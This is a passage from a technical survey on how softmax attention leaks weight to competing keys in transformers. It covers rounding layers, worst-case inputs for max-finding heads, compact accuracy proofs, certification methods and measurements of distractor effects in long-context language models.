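f(x) = 2·max(0, x − ¼) − 2·max(0, x − ¾)

This function is 0 up to ¼, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from ¾ onwards. It removes any error of up to ¼ in a value that should be 0 or 1, so the next layer starts from exact values and only the current layer's leak matters. Their constructions for logical formulas can therefore have any number of layers without the growth in Theorem 26.

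*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, calculates a gap that keeps the error to at most ¼ for values of 0 and 1 and at most N keys. It scales the scores until the smallest gap is ln(8N), so the general bound on the error is 2N/(8N) = ¼. The exact formula shows that a smaller gap is enough. Because the values differ by at most 1, the error is at most the leaked weight ε, which is at most ¼ when the gap is at least ln(3(N − 1)). For 1,000 keys, this lowers the required gap from 9.0 to 8.0.

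An error slightly above ¼ shrinks but does not disappear. A similar layer with a ramp between each pair of neighbouring integers turns the max-finding head's output of 6.68 into 6.86, because 0.68 lies on the ramp. A second such layer turns 6.86 into exactly 7. An output below 6.5 would end up at the wrong integer.

Rounding requires a larger feedforward network when there are more possible outputs. A network with ℓ layers of width m computes a function with at most (2m)^ℓ straight pieces, and Yang and colleagues show that rounding to p bits takes at least 2^p pieces. For 16 bits, a one-layer network needs a width of at least 32,768, and a two-layer network needs a width of at least 128. If the precision must grow with ln n, then either the depth must also grow with ln n or, at constant depth, the width must grow like a power of n. This problem arises for heads that output proportions because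 their correct outputs don't come from a fixed finite set.

### Arithmetic that drops the small weights

Low numerical precision can remove the leak without an extra layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* suggests multiplying the queries by a factor so large that exp(−βγ) rounds to zero. Softmax attention then exactly equals average-hard attention, as in the looped transformer construction that relied on gaps of 256.

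*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives a length from which only the top-scoring keys keep any weight. The network again subtracts the top score first, and it rounds the exponentials to p bits. For a gap of γ·ln n the exponential is n^(−γ), which falls to 2^(−p) when n reaches 2^(p/γ). With 16 bits and γ = 1, that length is 65,536 keys. In this model, attention concentrates more on the top-scoring keys as the text gets longer, the opposite of dispersion, because the gaps grow with ln n.

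Rounding the non-maximal keys' exponentials to zero before the softmax division gives all the weight to the maximal key, but rounding the finished weights to zero leaves the maximal key's weight unchanged. With 1,024 keys and every non-maximal key at a gap of 5, each non-maximal key has a weight of about 0.00085. If a coarse format rounded those weights to zero, the maximal key would still have a weight of only 12.7%, and the head's output would be 12.7% of that key's value.

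Coarse arithmetic also limits what a head can compute. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves that heads with fixed precision can't spread attention evenly over arbitrarily long inputs. A weight of 1/n eventually becomes too small to represent, and heads that compute proportions stop working. The paper also notes that real transformers have enough precision for even attention at practical lengths.

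*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that softmax and average-hard attention are equally expressive in fixed-precision transformers without position codes whose tokens attend only to earlier ones. This means that any task some network of one kind can solve, some network of the other kind can solve too, but replacing softmax in a given trained network can still change its output.

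### Changing one symbol in a long input

Suppose a head should copy one symbol, and we change that symbol. If the scores stay the same, the output changes by the weight on the maximal key times the difference between the old and new values. With bounded scores, that weight is of order 1/n, and so is the change in the output.

Michael Hahn's lemma in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, the source of the 1/n limit mentioned earlier, extends this to whole networks and to any input symbol except the last. It applies only to networks with soft attention, weights that don't depend on n, bounded position codes, and Lipschitz-continuous feedforward layers, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

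The proof proceeds layer by layer. The vector at the changed position can change by a constant amount, because the residual connection carries the change forward. The change reaches other positions only through attention. At those positions, the changed key has a weight of order 1/n, and the remaining keys have changed by only order 1/n, so their average also changes by only order 1/n. The attention weights shift too, which the published proof does not address, but this adds only another term of order 1/n. The constant that multiplies 1/n grows exponentially with the number of layers.

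Hahn's lemma limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that decides whether a string of bits starts with a 1. One head attends to the first symbol with a gap of c, and all the other symbols have the value zero. The network's output logit is

± ½ · exp(c)/(exp(c) + n − 1)

where the sign depends on the first symbol. This is the winner's weight times its value, so the leak shortens the output but never flips its sign. With c = 5, the probability of the right answer is 61% at 16 keys and 51.6% at 1,024. The answer is right every time, yet the cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability the model gives to the right answer, approaches that of a coin toss. Their transformer for deciding whether the number of 1s is odd behaves similarly. Both were perfectly accurate in tests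 on lengths up to 1,000.

Yang and colleagues observe that a module whose two possible outputs differ by order 1/n can't feed a module that requires a fixed difference. The rounding layer above, for example, has fixed thresholds at ¼ and ¾, so it would map both outputs to the same number once they were close enough.

Layer normalisation can restore the difference. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak arrange for the last vector to contain s, −s and zeros, where s is the output logit. Normalisation then stretches s to a fixed size, however small it was, and a final multiplication makes the network as confident as desired at any length. Hahn's lemma doesn't apply here because exact normalisation isn't Lipschitz-continuous. Real implementations add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, so they no longer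 stretch s to the fixed size once it is tiny. In Chiang and Cholak's tests with such a constant, cross-entropy was lower than without normalisation but still rose with length.

### Outputs that vary less in longer texts

When a head's attention has dispersed, its output averages over many keys, so different texts produce increasingly similar outputs. In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) prove that, for a fixed query and tokens drawn independently from a finite vocabulary, the variance of each entry of the head's output across random sequences tends to zero as the length grows. They assume that the average value vector is zero, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the weighted average converges to some fixed vector by the law of large numbers.

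One entry of the attention output in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B was measured on 100 sequences at each length n. For random tokens without position codes, its standard deviation fell roughly like 1/√n, so a text 100 times as long gave about a tenth of the variation. The standard deviation also fell clearly with position codes and with ordinary sentences, where the tokens are not independent.

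The shrinkage matters because the next layer was trained on outputs with a larger spread. Li and colleagues trained models with one attention head on inputs of up to 16 items and then tested them on much longer ones. The two tasks were retrieving the item with the highest priority and looking up an entry in a dictionary. Some models normalised the attention output before passing it on. The accuracies are averages over 100 training runs.

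| Task | Items | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the maximum | 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| | 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| | 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% |
| | 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% |
| Dictionary lookup | 16 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| | 1,024 | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| | 4,096 | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| | 16,384 | 17.8% | 22.4% |

Normalisation helped consistently but recovered only a small part of the loss. At 4,096 items, it regained 5 of the 55 percentage points lost on the first task. The error formula suggests that this is because normalisation can correct the length of (1 − ε)·v* + ε·μ but can't separate v* from μ. It restores the winner's value only if μ is close to zero or points the same way as v*. Li and colleagues also found that individual entries still varied less as sequences grew longer, even though normalisation kept the overall spread within each vector nearly constant.

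They attribute the improvement to this steadier spread. But their attention maps also show less dispersed attention in the models trained with normalisation, so some of the gain may come from a smaller leak. Comparing models trained with and without normalisation at equal ε would separate the two effects.

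## Constructing the worst input for a max-finding head

For a fixed head, the leak and the output error depend on the input tokens. Competing tokens do the most harm when they are slightly below the maximum and appear many times. The most harmful gap depends on how later layers use the head's output, and the input with the largest leak is often not the one with the largest error.

### The trained heads

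Gross and colleagues trained the same small transformer 151 times from different random seeds. It has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward layer, and it takes a list of four integers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, and each model trained on 384,000 random ones. The trained models output the largest number for 99.92% of all lists on average.

A model's answer has three ingredients.

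- The scores rise by an average of 1.236 for each unit of value, with a standard deviation of 0.056 across models. They hardly depend on the query token or on the order of the list.
- The head copies what it attends to. Full attention to a token puts that token's own output logit 21.7 above the average of the others.
- A direct path carries the last token's vector past the head and adds its own contribution to the output logits, with entries of about 2.5 in size.

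The examples below use an idealised head built from the first two averages. Token t has a score of 1.236t, and an attention weight of w on it adds 21.7w to the output logit for t and leaves the other logits unchanged.

### Distinct numbers and repeated runners-up

If all the numbers in a list differ, the competitors can be no closer than 1, 2, 3 and so on below the maximum. With x = exp(−1.236) = 0.29, their contributions to the competitor sum form a geometric series:

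S ≤ x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x)

The leak S/(1 + S) is then at most x, or 29.1%, at any length. With four consecutive numbers the leak is already 28.5%, so extending the list downwards adds almost nothing. For any head with evenly spaced scores, the limit is exp(−spacing).

Repeating the runner-up removes this limit, because each copy adds another 0.29 to S. The list 63, 62, 62, 62 has S = 0.87 and leaks 46.6% of the attention. No list of four can leak more in this head, since a non-maximal entry contributes most to S when it is exactly one unit below the maximum.

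### When the wrong number wins

The idealised head outputs the number that receives the most total attention, so copies of a single wrong number win once the leak passes one half, at S = 1. With three copies of the runner-up, S is 0.87 and the head is still correct, but a fourth copy raises S to 1.16 and makes the head output the runner-up.

For the list 63, 62, 61, 60, the output logit for 63 is 11.0 higher than the logit for 62. With three copies of 62, as in 63, 62, 62, 62, it is only 1.5 higher. With a fourth 62, the logit for 62 would be higher by 1.6.

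Together, k copies of a number d below the maximum get k·exp(−1.236d) times the attention weight of a single maximum. The number of copies needed to outweigh the maximum therefore grows exponentially with d.

| Distance below the maximum | Copies needed to outweigh one maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 41 |
| 4 | 141 |

Other competitors don't affect this comparison, because they reduce both numbers' weights in the same proportion. A leak above one half can therefore leave the answer unchanged if the competitors have different values. Three 62s and three 61s together take 53% of the attention from a single 63, but the 63 still has more weight than the three 62s combined or the three 61s combined.

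A margin of 1.5 is small enough that a real head's deviations from the averages can erase it. In the paper's main example model, the score difference per unit of value is 1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across pairs of numbers. Wherever it drops below ln 3, about 1.10, three copies of the runner-up outweigh the maximum. The direct path can also reverse a margin of 1.5. In the main example, that path slightly favours the last token in the list, so an adversary would put the maximum early and end with the runner-up. It also favours larger numbers, which works against the adversary.

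How well the head copies also varies. The lead of 21.7 is over the average wrong answer, and the strongest wrong answer comes closer. In the main example, when the head attends only to the maximum, the maximum's output logit is at least 7 above every other about 96% of the time. The head doesn't reliably copy the smallest numbers, up to about 6, so a list of only such numbers may get a wrong answer even if no attention leaks.

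Average accuracy barely reflects these worst cases. Only 252 of the 16.8 million lists consist of one maximum and three copies of the number just below it. A model that failed on all of them would lose 0.0015 percentage points of accuracy, while the average model gets about 13,000 lists wrong, an error rate of 0.08%.

### The worst error of an averaging head

Suppose instead that each value is the number itself, so the head outputs a weighted average, as in the earlier example that gave 6.68 for 3, 7, 6. Let a be the score slope and let m competitors lie at distances d₁ to d_m below the maximum. The error E, the leaked mass times the competitors' average distance, is

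E = Σ d_j·exp(−a·d_j) / (1 + Σ exp(−a·d_j))

A distant competitor would pull the average down further but gets less weight, so the worst distance lies in between. To find it, multiply out the denominator and collect the sums:

E = Σ (d_j − E)·exp(−a·d_j)

Each term on the right is largest when d_j = E + 1/a, where it equals exp(−aE − 1)/a. This follows from the fact that u·exp(−u) peaks at u = 1 with the value 1/e, which *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) also uses to bound how fast a softmax average can change. With m such terms,

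aE·exp(aE) ≤ m/e

The Lambert function W(z) is the number w for which w·exp(w) = z. Since the left side grows with E, the largest possible error is

E = W(m/e)/a

The error reaches this value when every competitor lies (1 + W(m/e))/a below the maximum. In the worst input, then, all the competitors are equal and lie 1/a below the head's output. At a = 1.236, this distance is 0.81.

| Competitors (m) | Worst distance | Leak at that distance | Worst error | Bound ln(m + 1)/a |
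|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 22% | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 38% | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| 19 | 2.04 | 60% | 1.23 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 72% | 2.13 | 3.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.39 | 82% | 3.58 | 5.59 |

With whole numbers, the competitors can't be exactly at the worst distance, but this makes little difference. The error is largest at a distance of 1 for three competitors (0.47) and at a distance of 4 for a thousand (3.51).

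The last column is a looser bound known from other fields. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves that a softmax-weighted average of n numbers lies within ln(n)/β of their maximum, with β in place of a. *Permute-and-Flip* (2020) gives the same kind of bound for the exponential mechanism, a data privacy method that picks an item at random with softmax probabilities. The mechanism's expected shortfall has the same formula as the averaging head's error. The logarithmic bound is easier to calculate, but for three competitors it is more than twice the true worst error.

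Dropping the denominator gives an even simpler bound, m/(e·a), because each competitor can then add at most 1/(e·a). The bound is a tolerable 0.89 for three competitors but grows to 298 for a thousand, which makes it useless there.

The largest leak and the largest error come from different inputs. A thousand competitors at distance 1 leak 99.7% of the attention but cause an error of just under 1, because the head outputs nearly the runner-up's value, which is only 1 below the maximum. At distance 4 they leak 87.7%, but the error is three and a half times as large.

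An averaging head can also fail where a copying head succeeds. If the list contains four copies of a number that is two less than the maximum, the leak is 25% and the copying head is still correct. The averaging head's output is 0.505 too low, so it rounds to a number that isn't in the list. If the copies are only one less than the maximum, the two heads fail at the same point, because the averaging head's error equals the leak.

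### Proving accuracy from a few worst cases

An analyst who knows the worst inputs can prove something about all the others without running the model on them. Gross and colleagues use this method to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. They combine a theorem that holds for every model of this design with a computation on each model's weights.

The worst case has to use attention weights that softmax can produce. Without this restriction, all the attention could go to the worst token, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest entry. The maximum would then get no attention, and the certified accuracy would be 0%.

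1. Fix the maximum, the query token (the last number in the list) and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's output logit minus the right one's is the sum of a direct-path term, a small positional term and a weighted average over the tokens. The model is right if this difference is negative for every wrong answer.
2. Replace each list with pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query token and one other number below the maximum. For the list 60, 63, 62, 61, the maximum is 63, the query token is 61, and the free positions hold 60 and 62. The pure versions put 60 in both free positions or 62 in both.
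3. Check every possible number of copies of the third token, since a token that is harmless once may not be harmless three times.
4. Assume the worst order. The position scores differ slightly, so order has some effect, but the worst order always groups equal tokens together once the positions are sorted by score. Two orders are then enough, ascending and descending. The proof takes the positional part of the copied output at its worst value separately.
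5. Count the lists that these checks cover, and divide by the number of all lists.

Step 2 is the main saving, and a short argument shows why it is valid. Let A be the weighted average for a list, and let v_t be the amount by which copying token t favours the wrong answer. Give each token the number

h(t) = (v_t − A)·exp(s_t)

where s_t is the token's part of the score. Weighted by position, these numbers add up to zero over the list, because A is the average. Now suppose two free positions hold different tokens x and y, and h(x) is larger than h(y). Replacing y with x makes the sum positive, so the average rises above A. Replacing x with y makes it negative, so the average falls below A. The mixed list therefore lies between the two purer ones. Repeating the step until all the free positions hold one token shows that some pure sequence is at least as bad as the original list.

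Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. It doesn't determine which token is worst, because a token that does less harm per unit of attention may do more damage overall if it draws more attention, just as in the averaging head. The computation therefore has to try every token. For lists of four numbers, that means checking about 179,000 combinations of maximum, query token, third token and number of copies, instead of 16.8 million lists.

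### Why shorter proofs certify less

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with averages and standard deviations over the 151 models.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (the true accuracy) | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 0.953 ± 0.009 | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2 million |
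| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2 million |

The proofs are named for how their running time grows with vocabulary size. The cubic proof, described above, takes about four million times less computation than brute force, with a loss of less than five percentage points.

The cubic proof loses those points partly because one failed check rules out many lists. For example, 63³ = 250,047 lists end in 63 and have three smaller numbers before it. If the model fails the check on 62, 62, 62, 63, the proof can't certify any of the 11,719 lists in this group that contain a 62, even though the model may get all but one of them right. The proof also takes the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each copied token, although in reality a single wrong answer has to beat the right one.

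The sub-cubic proof groups together all numbers at least g below the maximum, because checking every combination of maximum, query token and third token would take cubic time. For each group, it combines the strongest attention to any number in the group with the most harmful copying of any number in the group, even if these are two different numbers.

This works only if g is large enough to keep the leak small. In the main example model, a single non-maximal token can shift the output logits by about 43 in favour of a wrong answer. The maximum's lead is usually at least 7, so 7 is a cautious value. Scaled by the token's attention weight relative to the maximum's, the shift of 43 falls to 12.6 at distance 1, 3.7 at distance 2 and 1.1 at distance 3. Ignoring the direct path, three competitors at distance 2 could therefore overturn a lead of 7 in the worst case, but three at distance 3 could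 not.

The proof counts a list as wrong if it contains a non-maximal number less than g below the maximum. These lists have the largest leaks, and they are common. The share of four-number lists without such a number is almost exactly ((65 − g)/64)⁴, which is 94% for g = 2 and 77% for g = 5. Gross and colleagues found values of g mostly between 1 and 5 in the main example, so a sub-cubic proof can certify an accuracy far below the true one, even for a model that makes hardly any mistakes.

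The mean+diff trick recovers half of the certified accuracy by avoiding combinations of worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a sum is 10 or −10, depending on a shared variable such as the query token, the other part has the opposite sign, and each also varies by up to 1 for other reasons. The sum is never below −2, but adding the two parts' minima gives −22. The trick first averages one part over everything except the shared variable and moves that average into the other part. The large terms cancel, so the bound is no worse than −4.

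Further shortcuts approximate the score matrix by its dominant pattern, in which the score depends only on the key token's size. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the approximation is very good, but it is hard to prove with little computation that the remainder is small. In the main example, the remainder changes the difference between two keys' scores by at most 0.33, about a quarter of the effect of a one-unit difference in token size. A bound that avoids multiplying out the four matrices behind the scores allows an error of 17, equivalent to 14 units, because it has to assume that small errors in each matrix reinforce one another in the worst possible way. With this kind of bound, the average certified accuracy falls from 0.675 to 0.316.

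Gross and colleagues regard these compounding errors as the main obstacle to compact proofs. They suggest there may often be no short explanation of why the noise in a network's matrices doesn't accumulate. They also treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers in their proofs and leave the effect of rounding to future work.

### Longer lists and a larger vocabulary

The same proofs apply to longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models for this and estimated their true accuracies by sampling, because there are too many lists to check them all.

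| Numbers in the list | Possible values | Estimated true accuracy | Cubic | Sub-cubic | Without mean+diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.997 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.390 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.486 |

For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes. Certified accuracy still falls with length, as one would expect from the worst inputs. A longer list is more likely to contain a number just below the maximum (27% of lists of 20 do, compared with 6% of lists of four), and it has more positions for copies of that number.

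The cubic result for 20 numbers indicates that those models attend more sharply than the four-number ones. At a slope of 1.236, a single maximum would receive less attention than 18 copies of the runner-up combined. The cubic proof would then have to leave uncertified nearly every list that has the runner-up in a free position, which is at least a quarter of all lists, but it certifies 88%. For the maximum to outweigh the 18 copies, the slope has to exceed ln 18, about 2.9. The models probably learned steeper slopes because their training lists had more competitors.

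### Certification since 2024

A max-finding head is unusually easy to certify because its scores follow one simple pattern and its task has an exact answer. Gross and colleagues planned to move on to networks with a feedforward layer that learn modular addition, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) does this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross reported no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs so far. He did describe a difficulty similar to the compounding errors. Randomly chosen vectors may be nearly perpendicular to one another, but proving this requires checking every pair. A network might have to be rearranged so that it works systematically and not just on average.

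Later methods certify larger models by proving a narrower claim. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) replaces blocks of a transformer with simpler ones and bounds the error of each replacement on a chosen set of prompts. A theorem checked in the proof language Lean combines these bounds into one for the whole network. Andric applied the method to models of up to about 3 billion parameters. The certificate limits how much the simplified network can differ from the original, but it does not prove that the original gives the right answer.

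*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits (small parts of a network that account for a behaviour) with provable guarantees. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), one of these guarantees is that the circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. The latter paper also says that this approach and accuracy proofs still work only on small models.

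*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work to a bound on leakage. Its method lets every entry of the input vectors vary within a small radius and certifies that the same key keeps the highest score, or that chosen keys keep a minimum share of the attention. Like the pure-sequence argument, it gains precision by using the dependence between the softmax weights. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the second weight to equal the first. But the weights sum to 1, and so do the three lower limits, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

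They used 60 prompts to test two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had classified as attending to repeated words. At a radius of 0.0005, the first head's top key was certifiably stable in all 60 prompts and the second head's in only one. The original prompts alone would not have shown such a large difference, since the second head attended to the expected word in 36 of them.

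These certificates cover only small changes to the input. In the reported calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't extend to changing a single word, let alone to adding copies of a runner-up. Attention can also leak heavily when the top key is stable. One threshold for the attention on a chosen key is 20%, which a head can meet with 80% of its attention on other keys. Beyond the first layer, the reported certificates rely on a sampled error estimate with a safety factor, which is weaker than a fully analytical bound.

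Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed the leak before the proof. The model, about the size of GPT-2 small, used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can assign weights of exactly zero. In the part to be verified, Somani also replaced the learned attention with a short program that selects tokens by identity and position. A solver then confirmed that this circuit chooses the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The proof covers only the rebuilt circuit on those prompts. For a similar task with brackets, matching the model exactly required all 144 attention heads.

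## Measuring leakage in trained networks

Accuracy proofs still work only for small models, so for a large language model an analyst has to run the network and record what its attention heads do. Choosing the right comparison is harder than the arithmetic, because a longer text usually also contains more material that resembles the target.

### A procedure for one prompt

1. Choose the heads on separate inputs. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, takes the eight heads that give the relevant sentence the most attention in a short prompt and follows them into longer ones. Choosing heads on the measured inputs themselves would favour heads that happened to do well there. Averaging over all heads hides the few that matter. In the six models that Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, examined, 5% of the heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all attention on the target passage.
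2. Choose the query position. This is usually the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer. If the answer has several tokens, repeat the measurement at each.
3. Record the scores of all visible keys at that position, with position codes included. Fast attention routines don't store scores, so the analyst may have to recompute them from the queries and keys.
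4. Add up exp(score) over the target tokens, then over each group of competitors, such as the first token, the instructions, the filler and any passages that resemble the target. Grouping by gap also works. The target's weight is its own sum divided by the total.
5. Compare prompts that differ in only one respect. This takes at least a short prompt, a long one with neutral filler and an equally long one with lookalikes. The target should stay at the same relative position. At 16,000 words, the models of Chen, Wu and Hu detected harmful prompts 31 percentage points more often at the ends of a text than in the middle.

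In very long prompts, attention weights can become too small for the number format to represent. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem at 128,000 tokens, so they ranked heads by their average score on the right passage instead. But adding the same amount to all of a head's scores raises its rank on that measure without changing its weights. Using the logarithm of the target's weight avoids both problems. It equals the logarithm of the sum of the target's exponentiated scores minus the logarithm of that sum over all keys.

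### Weight on the first token

Many heads put much of their weight on the first token, which is called the attention sink. Suppose a target token has a score of 10, the first token has a score of 11, and 1,000 filler tokens each have a score of 2. The table shows the weights for this case and for the same case with 10,000 filler tokens.

| Group | Sum relative to the target | Weight | Weight with 10,000 filler tokens |
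|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| First token | 2.72 | 67.1% | 38.4% |
| Filler | 0.34 | 8.3% | 47.4% |

The first token has the highest score in this head, so the leaked mass ε is not a useful measure of attention to the target. The target's own weight is also hard to interpret, because it is low even before the filler has any effect and then falls only 1.7-fold when the filler grows tenfold. Without the first token, the same growth would reduce the target's share from 75% to 23%.

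Both figures are correct. The first is the share of the head's output that comes from the target, and the second measures how well the head separates the target from the filler. The ratio of the target's sum to the filler's sum removes the need to choose between them, because it doesn't depend on the sink and falls exactly tenfold.

### Average scores and summed exponentials

The attention softmax gives a passage depends on the sum of the exponentials of its tokens' scores, which a few high scores can dominate. Suppose the right passage has 100 tokens, one with a score of 8 and the rest with a score of 0, and a competing passage has 100 tokens that all score 1. The right passage gets about eleven times as much attention because its exponentials add up to 3,080, compared with 272 for the other passage, even though its average score is only 0.08, compared with 1.

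Average scores can therefore give the gap between two passages the wrong sign. The logarithm of the average of the exponentiated scores summarises a passage in one number on the same scale as the scores. It is 3.43 for the right passage here and 1 for its competitor.

### Attention to the maximum as a set grows

The model in the max-retrieval experiment of Veličković and colleagues has only one attention head, which avoids the problem of choosing heads. Each item in a set has a priority, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one of ten classes, drawn independently. The model has to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. It was trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 128 sets, with 5 to 16 items per set.

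They then plotted the attention weights of the 16 highest-priority items in each of 32 random sets, starting with sets of 16 items and repeatedly doubling the size. The drift towards evenly spread attention described earlier is harmful in this task because the other items usually have different classes from the top one.

The experiment illustrates the dispersion theorem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of items, because the gap between the top two priorities also shrinks as items are added. With uniformly distributed priorities, the average gap for n items is 1/(n + 1), so it falls from 0.059 for 16 items to 0.00006 for 16,384.

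In an idealised head whose scores rise linearly with priority, and whose priorities are evenly spaced, the leak is about exp(−a/n), where a is the slope and n is the number of items. A head that leaks 10% at 16 items would then leak 75% at 128. If all competitors instead stayed at one fixed gap below the top score, the leak would rise from 10% to only 48%. In the trained model, adding only low-priority items while holding the top two priorities fixed would separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of a smaller gap.

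Veličković and colleagues also looked for dispersion in Gemma 2B, a language model from 2024. They asked it for the maximum of a sequence, varied the number of elements, and plotted the entropy of each first-block head's attention weights. Entropy is −Σ a_j ln a_j, where a_j is the weight on key j. It is zero when one key has all the weight and ln n when n keys share it equally. They interpreted the curves as showing the same dispersion they saw in the single-head model.

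However, entropy is only a loose proxy for leakage. If a head leaks 10% of its attention evenly across the non-maximal keys, its entropy is 0.60 with 16 keys and 1.16 with 4,096, for the same leak. A head that puts all its weight on the first token has an entropy of zero. The plotted heads are also in the first block, where they receive only the vectors of single tokens, and the plot doesn't show which of them, if any, finds the maximum.

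### The first few hard distractors

Gao and colleagues varied the distractors while holding context length fixed. They placed a passage containing the answer to a question among distractor passages of 100 to 150 tokens, filling contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. To find hard distractors, they ran a keyword search for the question on Wikipedia and used a language model to remove any passages that contained the answer. The other distractors were random Wikipedia passages or one repeated filler text about green grass and blue sky. For each dataset and length, they raised the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100%.

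Their formula for the weight on the right passage follows from adding up exponentials. Let p be the share of hard distractors, and let the average gaps be Δ_h for hard distractors and Δ_e for easy ones. If there are R distractor tokens for each token of the right passage, the weight is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

with a = R·exp(−Δ_e) and b = R·exp(−Δ_h), where c covers the question and instructions. (The published version uses the total number of distractor tokens in place of R. It therefore leaves out the length of the right passage and makes the weight far too small.) Since b is larger than a, the weight falls as p rises. It also falls along a convex curve, steeply at first and then ever more slowly, because each further hard distractor joins a denominator that is already large.

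The last column below uses R = 1,024, c = 0, and gaps of 8.5 and 2.5, which come from the middle of the measured ranges. The other columns give accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with repeated filler as the easy distractor.

| Hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Calculated weight on the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% | 83% |
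| 1% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 49% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% | 10% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% | 1.2% |

For Llama, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 0.58 of the total loss in accuracy, where a proportional loss would be 0.1. The shares for the other two models are 0.63 and 0.50. (The paper's text attributes the 0.58 to Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed results list 0.63 for that model.) These shares are rough because each accuracy comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about 2 to 3.5 points, but the pattern still appears in most of the datasets at this length.

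The effect is much weaker in short contexts, as the formula predicts. A 4,000-token context holds only about 32 passages, so the first 10% is about three passages. By the formula, they account for 29% of the drop in attention, compared with 89% for the first 10% at 128,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy at 4,000 tokens didn't fall over the first 10%.

Accuracy falls less than the calculated attention weight. Llama still answers 62% of the questions correctly when the calculated weight on the right passage is about 1%. It may have learned some of the answers in training, and averaging the score gaps may understate the weight on the few tokens that contain the answer.

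The measured gaps support the formula's main assumption. In Llama's retrieval heads, Δ_e exceeded Δ_h by 5.83 on average, so a token in a hard distractor added about 340 times as much to the denominator as one in the filler. At that ratio, if 10% of the distractors are hard, they supply 97% of the distractors' total. The difference fell from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, so even more of the true curve's change occurs at small shares than it would with fixed gaps. Gao and colleagues chose the heads on 50 examples and measured the gaps on another 150. But the gaps are differences between average scores, so they have the weakness described above.

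*UNREAL* (2026) gives further evidence that content matters at a fixed length. With the correct passage always present, distractors retrieved by search lowered scores on a long-context test more than the same number of random distractors did, and the difference grew with the number of passages.

The attention formula fits the results of a filtering experiment less well. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens in two mixtures. They removed hard passages from the mixture that was 80% hard and 20% random, and random passages from the one that was 20% hard and 80% random. The gains in accuracy were nearly identical down to 47,000 tokens. Below that, removing hard passages helped more as the share of hard passages approached zero.

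In the second mixture, the number of hard passages stays at about 210. With the gaps used above, the weight on the right passage should therefore stay near 5% with or without the random passages, yet accuracy rose when they were removed. Either random passages draw much more attention than repeated filler, or a shorter context helps for a reason other than attention on the right passage. Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to the shorter context, but they report gaps only for the repeated filler and the hard passages, so the first explanation remains possible.

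### Attention and loss in single trials

Liu measured attention and answer quality in the same trials. Each prompt contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. The surrounding text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of statements in the same form, with subjects drawn from 51 nouns. Some of these statements give a different code for the river. The loss is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the right code's probability falls relative to a short prompt, so a loss of 0.69 means that the probability has halved.

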